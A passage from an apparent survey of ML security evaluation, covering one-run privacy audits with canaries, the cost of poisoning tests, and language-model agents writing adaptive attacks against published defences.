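- An algorithm publishes the entire dataset with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. A single run will probably reveal nothing, so the best possible guesser is right only 50.5% of the time on average.
- An algorithm takes a list of zeros and ones and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd. Someone who knows all the other entries can work out the missing one, but the auditor doesn't know them and can only guess.

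Repeated training avoids these problems, given the right pair of datasets and enough runs. Keinan and colleagues find that the main obstacle for DP-SGD, the standard private training algorithm, is interference between records, as in the odd-or-even example. They propose ways to reduce this interference, including an audit that adapts as it runs.

*UniAud* (2025) confirms the trade-off, reporting that one-run methods lose auditing power, especially as the number of canaries in a run increases. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a 2024 variant with better estimates, in which the auditor guesses which canary from each small set was in the training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) audits a released model without any new training. Because the training records were not chosen at random, the auditor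 has to correct for other differences between the records inside and outside the training data, as in an observational study.

Robustness evaluators can borrow only part of this. The one-run audit saves computation on measuring a leak, but a transductive evaluation already measures thousands of images in one run. The evaluator has to repeat the training to search for a batch that still works after the defender has trained on it, and canaries don't help with that search.

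Poisoning tests could benefit more. An evaluator could plant attacks on several target images in one run, instead of using 20 GPU-hours on each as Carlini did with FixMatch. But interference would be a worse problem than in privacy audits. A one-run privacy audit still gives a valid lower bound when canaries interfere, whereas one poisoning attack could help or hinder another. The evaluator would have to repeat some attacks separately to check for this.

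### Attacks written by AI agents

Besides the computation, an evaluation requires someone to design each adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that this design work can't be automated, because no single attack beat all the defences they studied. An AI agent could avoid the need for a single attack by writing a new one for each defence.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark in which language models have to break published defences on their own. One agent broke 75% of the defences written like homework exercises but only 13% of those in real research code, so much of the difficulty seems to have been in working with complicated code. These figures are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to current agents' abilities.

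Even a very capable agent would not reduce the compute needed to train the defence. If it tries 20 ideas against a defence that retrains, and tests each over ten rounds of retraining, it needs 200 training runs. Researchers often choose their ideas carefully because each one takes days of work, but an agent can produce ideas faster than the evaluator can test them. Running each attack on a small, weakened defence first would eliminate many of the bad ones before a full evaluation.
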